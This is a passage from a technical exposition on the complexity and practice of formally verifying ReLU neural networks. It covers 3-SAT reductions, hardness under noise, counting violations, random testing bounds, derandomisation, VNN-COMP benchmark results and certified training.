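Now round every input to 0 or 1, with 0.5 going up. If the clause is true after rounding, its contribution is now 1/3, and the formula shows that it was at most 1/3 before. If the clause is false after rounding, each literal value was at most 1/2 and therefore equal to its own δ. Then ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃ = D, so the contribution was min(D/3, 1/3) − D/3, which is at most 0, and it is now exactly 0. Rounding never lowers the contribution of any clause, so the maximum over the cube occurs at a corner:

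max g = (m − unsat)/3,

where unsat is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false.

The maximum of g is m/3 if the formula has a solution and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. A complete verifier that checks the property g ≤ m/3 − 1/6 therefore decides whether the formula has a solution. For example, suppose the formula consists of the eight clauses on three variables, one for each way of placing the negations. Every assignment makes exactly one clause false, so the maximum is 7/3 and the property g ≤ 2.5 holds. If we replace the clause that is false at (0, 0, 0) with a copy of one of the others, that assignment satisfies every clause, so the maximum rises to 8/3 and the property fails.

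Building the network takes time proportional to the length of the formula. A complete verifier that always finished in polynomial time would therefore solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, and P would equal NP. A verdict of "holds" on such a network is also hard to check, because it means the formula has no solution, and nobody knows a general way to give short proofs of that.

The hardness result predates this construction. Katz and colleagues proved in the 2017 *Reluplex* paper that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that verification is already hard for networks with one hidden layer and simple properties. Their extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also fills a gap in an earlier proof that the problem is in NP. A violation is a list of real numbers, so it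 can serve as a quickly checkable proof only if some violation has numbers whose length is polynomially bounded.

Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024), in *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that the problem remains hard even with one hidden layer, one output and any fixed input set that contains a small ball. The difficulty therefore does not come from depth or from a complicated set X. Their network consists of weighted copies of the small network above, |xᵢ − xⱼ|, one for each edge of a graph. It can produce a positive output exactly when the graph's nodes can be split into two groups with a positive total weight on the edges between them.

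### Does random noise make hard networks easy?

The clause network depends on exact fractions such as 1/2 and 1/3, so slightly different weights might remove its difficulty. The simplex method for linear programs offers a precedent. It can take exponential time on specially constructed problems, but Spielman and Teng showed in 2004 that its average time becomes polynomial when small random noise is added to the numbers in any such problem. This approach, which considers the worst-case problem but averages over the noise, is called smoothed analysis.

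Soltanalian proved that noise does not make exact verification tractable in the same way. An adversary chooses a network with weights between −1 and 1, and then every weight and bias receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005. The results are rounded and clipped to lie between −2 and 2. No complete verifier runs in expected polynomial time on every network the adversary could choose, unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Most complexity theorists expect that NP is not contained in BPP.

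The proof needs the two possible answers to differ by more than a single clause. Håstad showed in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that have a solution from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least 10% of the clauses false. The maximum of g is m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second. A threshold halfway between these values is m/60, or about 0.017m, away from each. The noise affects up to 14m + 4 parameters, so its total effect also grows with m, but Soltanalian's upper bound on that effect averages about 0.009m. The probability that the noise changes the correct verdict is at most e^(−m/8), which is below 0.04% for 64 clauses. A verifier that was fast on the noisy network would therefore almost always give the right answer about the original formula.

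If the two cases differed by only one clause, larger networks would tolerate less noise. Soltanalian simulated this with up to 128 copies of a small network and measured the noise level at which the bound guaranteed the verdict half the time. That level fell from about 0.00115 for one copy to 0.0000085 for 128 when only one copy contained the unsatisfiable clauses, but it barely changed when every copy contained them.

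The theorem covers only networks that an adversary designed, and only a small amount of noise. It does not establish how long verification takes on typical trained networks, and it does not rule out polynomial-time algorithms for restricted classes of networks, such as those with few unstable neurons, few inputs or wide safety margins from training.

### When 2ᵏ overstates the work

With k unstable neurons, exact verification has to check at most 2ᵏ activation patterns, and this limit can be far higher than the number of checks needed. In the eight-clause network, all 32 neurons are unstable on the cube, which gives 2³², or about 4.3 billion, patterns. But the maximum always occurs at a corner, and a cube with three inputs has only eight corners, so checking those is enough to find it.

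Few inputs also limit the number of patterns that can occur at all. With two inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a straight line in the plane. The nth line crosses the earlier ones at no more than n − 1 points, so it passes through at most n existing regions and cuts each in two. Three lines therefore create at most 1 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 7 regions, so at least one of the eight patterns covers no area. For n neurons and d inputs, the largest possible number of regions is

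C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d),

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. For 50 neurons and 5 inputs the sum is 2,369,936. At a million linear programs a second, that takes 2.4 seconds rather than 36 years. The saving disappears once there are at least as many inputs as neurons, because the sum is then 2ⁿ. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so all 2⁵⁰ patterns of a layer of 50 neurons can occur.

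For deeper networks, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, describe an algorithm that finds the regions layer by layer. Within each region of the first layer, the second layer's weighted sums are linear functions of the input, so they cut the region with flat boundaries as before. The algorithm stores the inequalities and the linear function of every piece, and then cuts the pieces with the next layer. At the end, it solves one linear program per region for each condition on the output. For a network with ℓ layers, of which ℓ − 1 are hidden, and at most n neurons in each, the total time is

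n^((ℓ−1)d) · poly(N),

where N is the number of bits needed to write down the problem and poly(N) is a polynomial in N.

For a fixed number of inputs and layers, this bound is polynomial in the width of the network, but both numbers are in the exponent. A network with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons has at most 2,369,936⁶ regions by this argument, or about 1.8 × 10³⁸. That is far fewer than the 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns of 300 unstable neurons, but still too many to list.

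Depth alone can produce exponentially many regions. The function

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another copy doubles the number of straight pieces, so 50 copies in a row have 2⁵⁰ pieces, with just one input and 100 neurons. With exact limits, only one neuron in each copy is unstable, so here the estimate of 2ᵏ is exactly right. Froese and colleagues prove that deciding whether a network can produce a positive output is NP-hard even for a single input if the number of layers is unrestricted.

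For shallow networks, a better algorithm might keep d out of the exponent of n. A running time such as 2ᵈ·N³ would be practical for a wide network with ten inputs. Computer scientists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if an algorithm can solve it in time f(d)·Nᶜ, for some function f and a constant c that does not depend on d. Froese and colleagues give evidence that verification has no such algorithm. They start from the problem of finding one node of each colour in a graph with k colours, such that all k nodes are connected to each other. Trying every combination takes about nᵏ steps for n nodes.

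Their construction turns the graph into a network with one hidden layer and only k inputs, one for each colour. It gives every node its own whole number, chosen so that the sum of any two identifies the pair. A single input can then represent a chosen node, and the sum of two inputs shows whether their nodes share an edge. The maximum output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if the graph contains the required group, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. For three colours, the maximum is 6 with the group and at most 5 without it. A fixed-parameter algorithm for verification would therefore give one for the graph problem, which is W[1]-hard. W[1] plays a role like that of NP in ordinary complexity theory, and researchers commonly believe that its hardest problems have no fixed-parameter algorithms. Verifying networks with more layers is hard for higher classes of the same kind. Froese and colleagues prove the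 same worst-case hardness for approximating the maximum within any constant factor.

### What the lower bounds assume

All of these results are conditional, because they show only that a fast verifier would contradict an unproven assumption. One of these assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. It states that no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than n. Froese and colleagues had also concluded that their n^((ℓ−1)d) enumeration is essentially optimal if the hypothesis is true. The latest version of their paper, from 3 September, predates the refutation. OpenAI was the first to publish an algorithm that breaks the 3-SAT limit, and Anthropic followed with *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). Both companies used AI models to find the algorithm and verified the result in the proof-checking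 language Lean. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports a simpler refutation, which was available by late November.

*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm as 2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))), apart from a polynomial factor. The exponent grows almost as fast as n. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better version of the algorithm is just an exhaustive search for every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every formula that fits in a computer's memory. The algorithm therefore doesn't make any verifier faster in practice.

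If the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false, the argument that region enumeration is essentially optimal no longer holds, although a better algorithm may still not exist. The W[1]-hardness result would still be relevant because it relies on a weaker assumption, that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable. The hypothesis implies this assumption, but the assumption could be true even if the hypothesis is false.

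NP-hardness rules out a polynomial-time complete verifier only if P and NP are different, which was still unproven in early December 2026. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) put the probability that they differ at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, then raised it by a point in November when Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of the same conjecture. If P equalled NP, a polynomial-time complete verifier would exist, but it might be too slow to use.

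Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not show that exact verification needs exponential time. It would rule out polynomial time but not the many growth rates between polynomial and exponential, which the new 3-SAT algorithm shows are a real possibility. The exponential times in this section are therefore worst cases for known algorithms, not a proven minimum for all algorithms. Such a proof would also reveal little about how hard any particular network is to verify. Lance Fortnow points out in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity blog, 2026) that P ≠ NP is compatible with solvers that work well on the problems people care about.

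## Which part of the question makes the difference?

Exact verification and random testing differ in what they ask, how much error they allow and whether they draw inputs at random. To find out which difference accounts for the cost, we can keep the network and the property fixed and change only the question:

- Existence: does any input violate the property?
- Exact count: how many inputs violate it?
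- Additive estimate: what fraction p of inputs violates it, to within ±ε?
- Relative estimate: what is p, to within a factor of two?

Counting needs a finite set of inputs, so the inputs here are strings of d bits, and D is the uniform distribution on them.

### Four answers for the 100-bit network

The single neuron described earlier outputs 1 for a secret string s and 0 for every other string of 100 bits, and the property is that the output is 0. A second network is identical except that its bias is lower by 1. Its weighted sum is minus the number of positions where the input x differs from s. This is never positive, so the output is always 0 and the second network has no violation.

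| Question | Correct answer with the secret string | Correct answer with the lower bias |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | yes | no |
| Exact count | 1 | 0 |
| Additive estimate, ε = 0.01 | anything from 0 to about 0.01 | anything from 0 to 0.01 |
| Relative estimate | anything from 2⁻¹⁰¹ to 2⁻⁹⁹ | exactly 0 |

Only the additive estimate allows the same answer for both networks, and 26,492 random tests are enough to give it with 99% confidence. Answering any of the other questions requires telling the networks apart, which means detecting one violation among 2¹⁰⁰ inputs. That is easy for this neuron because s can be read from its weights, but the translation from 3-SAT shows that the existence question is NP-complete for networks in general.

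### What an exact count adds

The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") consists of the functions that count the solutions of an NP problem, such as the number of assignments that satisfy a formula. A counting problem is #P-complete if it belongs to #P and a fast algorithm for it would lead to a fast algorithm for every function in the class. Marzari and colleagues proved that counting a network's violations is #P-complete.

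NP-completeness alone doesn't imply this, because a translation between two problems can preserve whether a solution exists without preserving how many there are. The proof therefore needs a translation that keeps the number. The clause network from the 3-SAT translation does so on inputs of zeros and ones, since such an input reaches the output m/3 exactly when it satisfies all m clauses. Marzari and colleagues use a simpler formula for each clause,

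1 − max(0, 1 − (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + ℓ₃)),

which is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. Here the restriction to zeros and ones is essential. For the clause "X₁ or X₂ or X₃", the input (0.5, 0.5, 0) also gives 1, so a count over a finer grid would include inputs that are not assignments at all.

Counting solutions can be hard even when deciding whether one exists is easy. Suppose n workers are each qualified for some of n jobs. A polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether every worker can be given a different job they are qualified for. The number of ways to do this is the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones, which Valiant showed in 1979 is #P-complete to compute. As Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) recounts, Toda later proved that a fast algorithm for the permanent would solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP to questions of the form "is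 there an x such that for every y …". Nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that additions and multiplications alone can't compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps, but ordinary programs can also use other operations.

The algorithm in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* also counts solutions, so in theory it gives the exact count for clause networks in less than exponential time. It offers little for other networks. According to Computational Complexity, the speed-up does not carry over to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

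### Why a factor of two does not help

Estimating p, the fraction of inputs that are violations, to within a factor of two is NP-hard. Suppose a method always returns a number A between p/2 and 2p. If the network has no violation, A is 0. If even one of the 2ᵈ inputs is a violation, A is at least 2^(−d−1), which is tiny but positive. Checking whether A is positive therefore answers the existence question, which is itself NP-hard. The same argument works for a factor of a million.

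*Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) also concludes, from Karp and Luby's 1985 work, that no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant-factor approximation unless P = NP. Randomisation wouldn't help either, since a fast randomised algorithm with the same guarantee would put NP inside BPP.

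The relative estimate still seems easier than the exact count. Stockmeyer showed in 1983 that a randomised algorithm could approximate such counts in polynomial time if it had a fast way to answer existence questions. The algorithm picks a random set of input positions and tosses a coin to decide whether to keep the inputs with an even or an odd number of ones there. Each condition removes about half of the violations. If some violation usually survives ten conditions but not many more, the network has very roughly 2¹⁰ violations. Running the procedure on several copies of the network together narrows the margin to a factor of two. The estimate is therefore close in difficulty to the existence question, whereas an exact count would, by Toda's theorem, make it possible to solve a much wider range of problems.

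The relative estimate is hard when a network has very few violations. If a tester knows that p is at least 1%, an additive estimate with ε = 0.005 is within a factor of two of p, and 105,966 random tests give such an estimate with 99% confidence.

Some existence questions are easy because the inputs they ask about are common if they exist at all. One example is whether an expression built from variables by addition and multiplication ever differs from zero. If it does and its degree is at most D, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma guarantees that setting the variables to random whole numbers between 1 and 100D makes it zero with probability at most 1%. One test therefore settles the question with 99% confidence. ReLU networks have no such guarantee, because even a single neuron can be positive on one string and zero on all others.

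### How many queries it takes to find a hidden violation

If the tester can submit inputs and read outputs but can't see the weights, finding the violation provably takes an exponential number of queries, whether or not P equals NP.

Choose s uniformly at random from the 2ᵈ strings. Every output is 0 until the tester submits s. A deterministic method may base each query on earlier answers, but while those answers are all 0, it follows the same list x₁, x₂, x₃, … whatever s is. The first q strings on the list include s with probability at most q/2ᵈ. A randomised method is a random choice among deterministic ones, so the same limit applies. Since the limit holds on average over s, every method has some s that it finds within q queries with probability at most q/2ᵈ.

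For d = 100, an even chance of success takes at least 2⁹⁹ queries, or about 20 trillion years at a billion queries a second. To be certain there is no violation, the tester has to try all 2ᵈ strings, because any string left out could be s.

The same proof covers more common violations. Suppose the neuron depends only on the first j bits, so that p = 2⁻ʲ. Each query hits a violation with probability at most p, so q queries succeed with probability at most qp, and an even chance of success takes at least 1/(2p) queries. Independent random queries need 1/p on average and reach an even chance after about 0.69/p. For j = 20, where p is about one in a million, an even chance takes at least 524,288 queries with any method and about 727,000 with random querying. When nothing is known about where the violations are, no strategy for choosing queries can do much better than choosing them at random.

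Violations can be hidden this way even if no one planted them. In *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of agents on a grid game and a robot navigation task, and found that unsafe inputs can cluster in small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to reach.

The bound does not apply to a verifier that reads the weights, and P ≠ NP amounts to the conjecture that reading them is not enough in the worst case. In a December 2026 post on Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow gives a similar intuition for believing P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, some algorithm could always find a needle in a haystack with almost no structure, which seems impossible to him. He adds that this is not a proof, because a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails.

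### Is randomness what makes the estimate cheap?

Random testing uses random draws and tolerates some error, and either could explain why it needs less computation than exact verification. One way to separate their effects is to ask whether a deterministic algorithm could also produce an estimate with additive error in polynomial time.

Complexity theorists study this as the circuit acceptance probability problem. Given a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with d input bits and one output bit, the task is to estimate, to within ±ε, the fraction of inputs for which the circuit outputs 1. A network with finite-precision weights, combined with the check for a violation, can be rewritten as such a circuit, so the additive estimate is a special case.

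An efficient deterministic way to estimate the fraction of inputs on which a circuit outputs "yes" would make randomness unnecessary for a very wide range of problems, those in the class BPP. A randomised algorithm for such a problem becomes a circuit whose inputs are coin flips once the problem's own input is fixed. The circuit outputs "yes" for at least two thirds of coin sequences if the answer is yes and for at most one third if the answer is no, so estimating that fraction to within 0.1 is enough to determine the answer.

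The conjecture P = BPP states that every problem in BPP has a deterministic polynomial-time algorithm. The additive estimate needs a slightly stronger version. On every input, a BPP algorithm's probability of answering "yes" must be well away from 1/2, but a network's p can take any value, including one right next to the threshold. The stronger version, prBPP ⊆ prP, covers problems where either answer is acceptable in such borderline cases. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) calls it a central question in the field. Results by Impagliazzo, Nisan and Wigderson in the 1990s show that the stronger version follows from the plausible assumption that some problem solvable in time 2^O(n) requires circuits of exponential size.

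Their proof uses the hard problem to build a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short seed into a long string of bits. No circuit below a certain size can tell these strings from coin flips with an advantage greater than ε. The seeds are short enough that there are only polynomially many, so a deterministic tester can run the network on the string from every seed and report the share of violations. If that share differed from p by more than ε, the network and its check would form a small circuit that tells the strings from coin flips, which contradicts the guarantee.

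This may seem to conflict with the earlier result that any fixed list of test inputs fails on some network. Such a network can have one neuron for each string on the list, which outputs 1 for that string only, so the outputs add up to 1 on every listed string. For a list of 26,492 strings of 100 bits, this takes only about 2.6 million weights.

To avoid this, the list has to grow with the network, but it doesn't have to grow exponentially. By the union bound in the section on random tests, a random list of about 55 billion inputs will very probably give an accurate estimate for every network with a million 16-bit weights at once. Good fixed lists of that length therefore exist for any given property, but nobody can yet prove that a program can construct such lists quickly.

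If the conjecture is true, tolerating additive error reduces the work from exponential to polynomial for a tester who knows the network or a limit on its size. Random draws then help less, by keeping the number of tests from growing with the network. They are indispensable only if the tester knows neither the network nor a limit on its size. In that case, if a deterministic tester has tried fewer than 98% of all inputs and seen no violation, the true p could be 0 or more than 2%, and no estimate is within one percentage point of both.

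John Gill, who defined BPP in the 1970s, conjectured that P and BPP are different. According to *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026), the question is unsolved, but an overwhelming number of computer scientists now believe, "through clenched teeth", that the classes are equal, because they find the assumption about circuits more believable than the alternative. The history of primality testing also supports this belief. Miller's deterministic test of 1975 relied on the extended Riemann hypothesis, and Rabin replaced it with random draws in 1980. Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena published a deterministic test in 2004 that needs neither.

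In October 2026, OpenAI proved the corresponding statement for algorithms with very little memory, L = RL = BPL. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes the result as a full derandomisation of that class, and the same blog's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that a proof in Lean followed within days. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science from the same release, and P = BPP is not among them. A proof of the stronger version would also have to prove new limits on what small circuits can compute, because derandomisation implies such limits.

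If P equalled NP, P = BPP would also follow, because Lautemann's proof places BPP in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, and the whole hierarchy would collapse to P. So the additive estimate would not need randomness even if existence questions turned out to be solvable in polynomial time, which is unlikely.

### CountingProVe

Marzari and colleagues also tried to count violations in practice. Their exact method uses a complete verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains a violation and whether it contains an input that is not one. If either answer is no, the box needs no further checking. Otherwise, the method cuts the box in half and repeats the process on each half. On small networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, it took between three and four hours. With five or ten inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

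Their approximate method, CountingProVe, follows a single random path through the boxes instead of visiting all of them. At each step, it samples inputs to see where the violations lie, cuts the box so that about half of the violations it found fall on each side, and tosses a coin to decide which side to keep. After c cuts, the box is small enough for an exact count. The estimate of the violation rate is

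2^(c−β) · (violations in the last box)/(all inputs in the original box),

where β is a small safety margin. CountingProVe repeats this t times and reports the smallest estimate as a lower limit.

The guarantee holds no matter how well the method places its cuts. Any given violation survives c coin tosses with probability 2⁻ᶜ, so without the safety margin the average estimate would equal the true rate. The margin lowers the average by a factor of 2^(−β), and by Markov's inequality a single estimate is then too high with probability at most 2^(−β). The lower limit is wrong only if all t estimates are too high, which has probability at most 2^(−βt). For β = 0.02 and t = 350, that is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. To obtain an upper limit, CountingProVe applies the same procedure to the inputs that are not violations. Marzari and colleagues state at least 99% confidence for the interval, but that figure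 applies to each limit separately. By the union bound, both limits are correct with at least 98.4% confidence.

CountingProVe bounded the violation rate of 34 ACAS Xu networks for the property that "clear of conflict" never gets the highest score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The intervals averaged 2.83 percentage points wide and took about four hours each, while the exact count timed out after 24 hours on every network. For network 2.7, the interval ran from 2.35% to 5.22%, so the violations there are not just isolated points.

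Plain random testing would have given narrower intervals much faster. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 weights, so 26,492 tests take roughly 350 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in under a second. Hoeffding's inequality then gives an interval at most two percentage points wide at 99% confidence. CountingProVe was set to use three million sample points to place a cut, and the same number of uniform tests on the whole input set would estimate p to within about a tenth of a percentage point.

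The method also does not detect rare violations. Even with perfect cuts and no violations, the safety margin keeps the upper limit at 1 − 2^(−0.02), or about 1.4%. On five networks for which another ACAS Xu property is known to hold, CountingProVe's upper limits on the violation rate were still 2.3% to 2.9%. Lowering the 1.4% minimum to one in a million would take about 4.9 million repetitions instead of 350. On the 100-bit network, the lower limit would rise above zero only if the last box contained s in every repetition.

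The complexity results concern only the hardest networks, and in these experiments it was much easier to determine whether a violation exists than to count violations. The complete verifier α,β-CROWN found a violation in about eight seconds on each of three ACAS Xu networks, and took 74 and 85 seconds to prove that two others had none. CountingProVe had spent four hours on one of those two, network 3.3, and reported an interval from 0 to 2.54% for the violation rate.

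In their later paper on safe regions, Marzari and colleagues relied on sampling more directly. Their tool, ε-ProVe, draws n random inputs from a box and marks the box as safe if none is a violation. If some but not all of the inputs are violations, it splits the box. With confidence 1 − Rⁿ, at least a fraction R of a box marked safe is safe. The same formula applies to a series of tests without a violation. The tool produces a map of where the network is mostly safe, but any box on the map may still contain a violation.

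## How far does exact verification get in practice?

The hardness results leave open how long a verifier takes on the networks that people actually train. The best evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports how seven tools did on 25 benchmarks, which are sets of related tasks. Whoever proposed a benchmark set a time limit for each task, up to a total of six hours per benchmark. All tools ran on rented machines of equal cost, and the teams had to fix their settings before they saw the final tasks. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout or an "unknown" earned nothing, so guessing raised a tool's expected score only if it was right more than 15 times out of 16.

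The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of the 2,699 tasks in the main part of the competition, or 95%. It proved the property in 1,493 of them and found a violation in the other 1,082. This total depends heavily on the choice of tasks, since 1,080 of them come from one benchmark of small sentence classifiers. The results for individual benchmarks are more informative:

| Benchmark | What the networks do | Parameters | Inputs | Tasks | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
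|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | keep a drone stable | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% |
| safeNLP | classify sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | avoid aircraft collisions | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| ViT | classify images (transformers) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% |
| CORA | classify images | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | classify images | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |
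| TinyImageNet | classify images | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% |
| TLL Verify Bench | compute synthetic functions | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| VGGNet16 | classify images | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

α,β-CROWN won again in July 2026, when it solved 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, according to Ladner and colleagues. On CIFAR-100 it solved 160 tasks instead of 129 with the same limit of 100 seconds each, although the images are a random selection and may have been easier. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks. Two people at Stony Brook University created it in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code.

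One of the 2026 competition's organisers entered a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, which searches for a violation and then computes bounds without splitting the problem into cases. It found 1,007 violations, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but completed only 544 proofs, 27% as many. This suggests that most violations in the competition are fairly easy to find, and that splitting into cases matters mainly for proofs.

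### Why the largest network was not the hardest

α,β-CROWN solved all of the VGGNet16 tasks but only 125 of the 200 tasks in the ViT benchmark, even though VGGNet16 has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the ViT transformers. More parameters make each bound slower to compute, but they do not necessarily add unstable neurons. Some VGGNet16 tasks let only a single pixel change, which can leave most neurons stable. The LSNC-ReLU network has just 275 parameters, but the verifier has to consider a whole region of possible drone states, and α,β-CROWN was the only tool to score on that benchmark in 2025.

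When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input region instead of the neurons. Cutting each side of a square into 1,024 pieces gives about a million small boxes, each with fewer unstable neurons. This helps explain why networks with two inputs and up to 67 million parameters can be verified. For an image of 3,072 numbers, cutting every side even once gives 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

The ReluSplitter benchmark targets unstable neurons directly. It rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with fewer stable neurons. Take the two-neuron network from earlier, with x₁ between 0.6 and 0.9 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.4. The weighted sum z = x₁ − x₂ then lies between 0.2 and 0.8, so its neuron is always on and outputs z. But z also equals

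max(0, z − 0.5) − max(0, 0.5 − z) + 0.5,

and both neurons in this expression are unstable. In 2025, the tool nnenum solved every ACAS Xu task but only 11% of the ReluSplitter tasks, while α,β-CROWN solved 78% of them. The benchmark includes image classifiers as well as ACAS Xu networks, so the rewriting is not the only reason for the drop.

The percentages also depend on how the tasks were selected. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed the ViT, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks, left out images that a quick bound was enough to verify. A random sample of images would have given higher success rates.

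Like the hardness proofs, the SAT ReLU benchmark translates 3-SAT formulas into networks. It uses 100 random formulas with up to 100 variables, and α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all of them in 2025. PyRAT found a solution for each of the 50 formulas that have one, but proved only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable. Formulas of this size are small for modern logic solvers, so solving all 100 is consistent with a running time that grows exponentially in the worst case.

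### What "verified" means for ACAS Xu

Verifiers have improved a lot on the collision-avoidance networks. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons, which allows up to about 10³⁸ linear regions. The original proof attempts took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per task, and three tools solved all 186 tasks in 2025, as did three in 2026.

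A verifier can also solve a task by finding a violation. The properties hold in 139 of the tasks and fail in 47, so the prototype networks do not satisfy the whole specification. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks, and the other six apply to one network each. The properties also concern only one advisory at a time. To prove that two aircraft never collide, a verifier would have to follow a whole encounter, in which each advisory changes the aircraft's course and therefore the network's next input.

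### Shrinking the search

In a branch-and-bound search, α,β-CROWN computes a linear lower bound on the safety margin for each case. The margin is positive when the property holds. If the bound did not settle the case, the verifier used to discard the bound and split the case again. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., NeurIPS 2025) uses the bound to rule out part of the case before splitting.

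Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 and the margin is at least x₁ + 0.5·x₂ − 0.4. The property holds wherever this expression is positive, so any violation must satisfy

x₁ + 0.5·x₂ ≤ 0.4.

Neither input is negative, so x₁ can be at most 0.4 and x₂ at most 0.8. The verifier can clip the unit square to a rectangle with 32% of its area.

A neuron with the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 1 is unstable on both the full square, where the sum ranges from −1 to 1, and the rectangle, where it still reaches 0.2. The inequality gives a tighter limit. Doubling it yields 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.8, so x₁ + x₂ is at most 0.8 and the weighted sum is at most −0.2. The neuron is therefore off wherever a violation could occur, and the verifier doesn't have to split it.

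Clipping the box takes little computation and tightens the bounds on every neuron at once. Finding the best multiplier, which is 2 in this example, takes longer, so the verifier does it only for selected neurons. This step searches over just one number, so it is about 880 times faster than a standard linear programming solver, with comparable accuracy.

Clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% on the LSNC benchmark. For a controller that balances a pole on a cart, it reduced the running time from 1,602 seconds to 484 with the approximate method and 142 with the exact one. Verification of a drone controller timed out without clipping and took 22 hours with the exact method. These searches still involve tens of millions of subproblems or more, although the networks have only a few inputs. On another benchmark, the exact method took more time than it saved, increasing the running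 time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds, while the approximate method reduced it to 1,194.

The search trees are much smaller for small image classifiers. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, report trees of 163 to 2,535 subproblems for five such networks. They noticed that the bound almost always improves with each split along a branch. Their method therefore splits several neurons at once and goes back only to find where the proof first succeeds. This cut the average running time by 17% to 30%.

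Another way to shrink the tree is to bound several neurons jointly, which can capture, for example, that two of them are never on together. Doing this for every neuron takes a lot of computation, so Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, do it only for the neurons that a verifier would otherwise be most likely to split. With this change, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more tasks on networks that classify handwritten digits, and its running time fell by 17%.

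### Training a network to be verifiable

Developers can also make the network easier to verify. In certified training, the training program computes bounds on the network's outputs over a small box around each training image. It then adjusts the weights to reduce both errors on the image and errors that the bounds do not rule out within the box. This favours networks for which simple bounds are tight.

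Ladner and colleagues list results for six networks trained this way. In the table, r is the largest permitted change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that no permitted change alters the label.

| Images and network | r | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts after 1,000 seconds |
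|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Networks trained only for accuracy label more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training for r = 2/255 thus lowers accuracy by more than ten percentage points, and training for r = 8/255 lowers it by a further 26, even though changes of these sizes are hard to see.

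Even on these six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 proof attempts hit the time limit. The wide CIFAR-10 network seems less robust than the standard one at r = 2/255, but if the property held in every case that timed out, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, against 72.6% for the standard network. The timeouts therefore make it impossible to tell which network is more robust.

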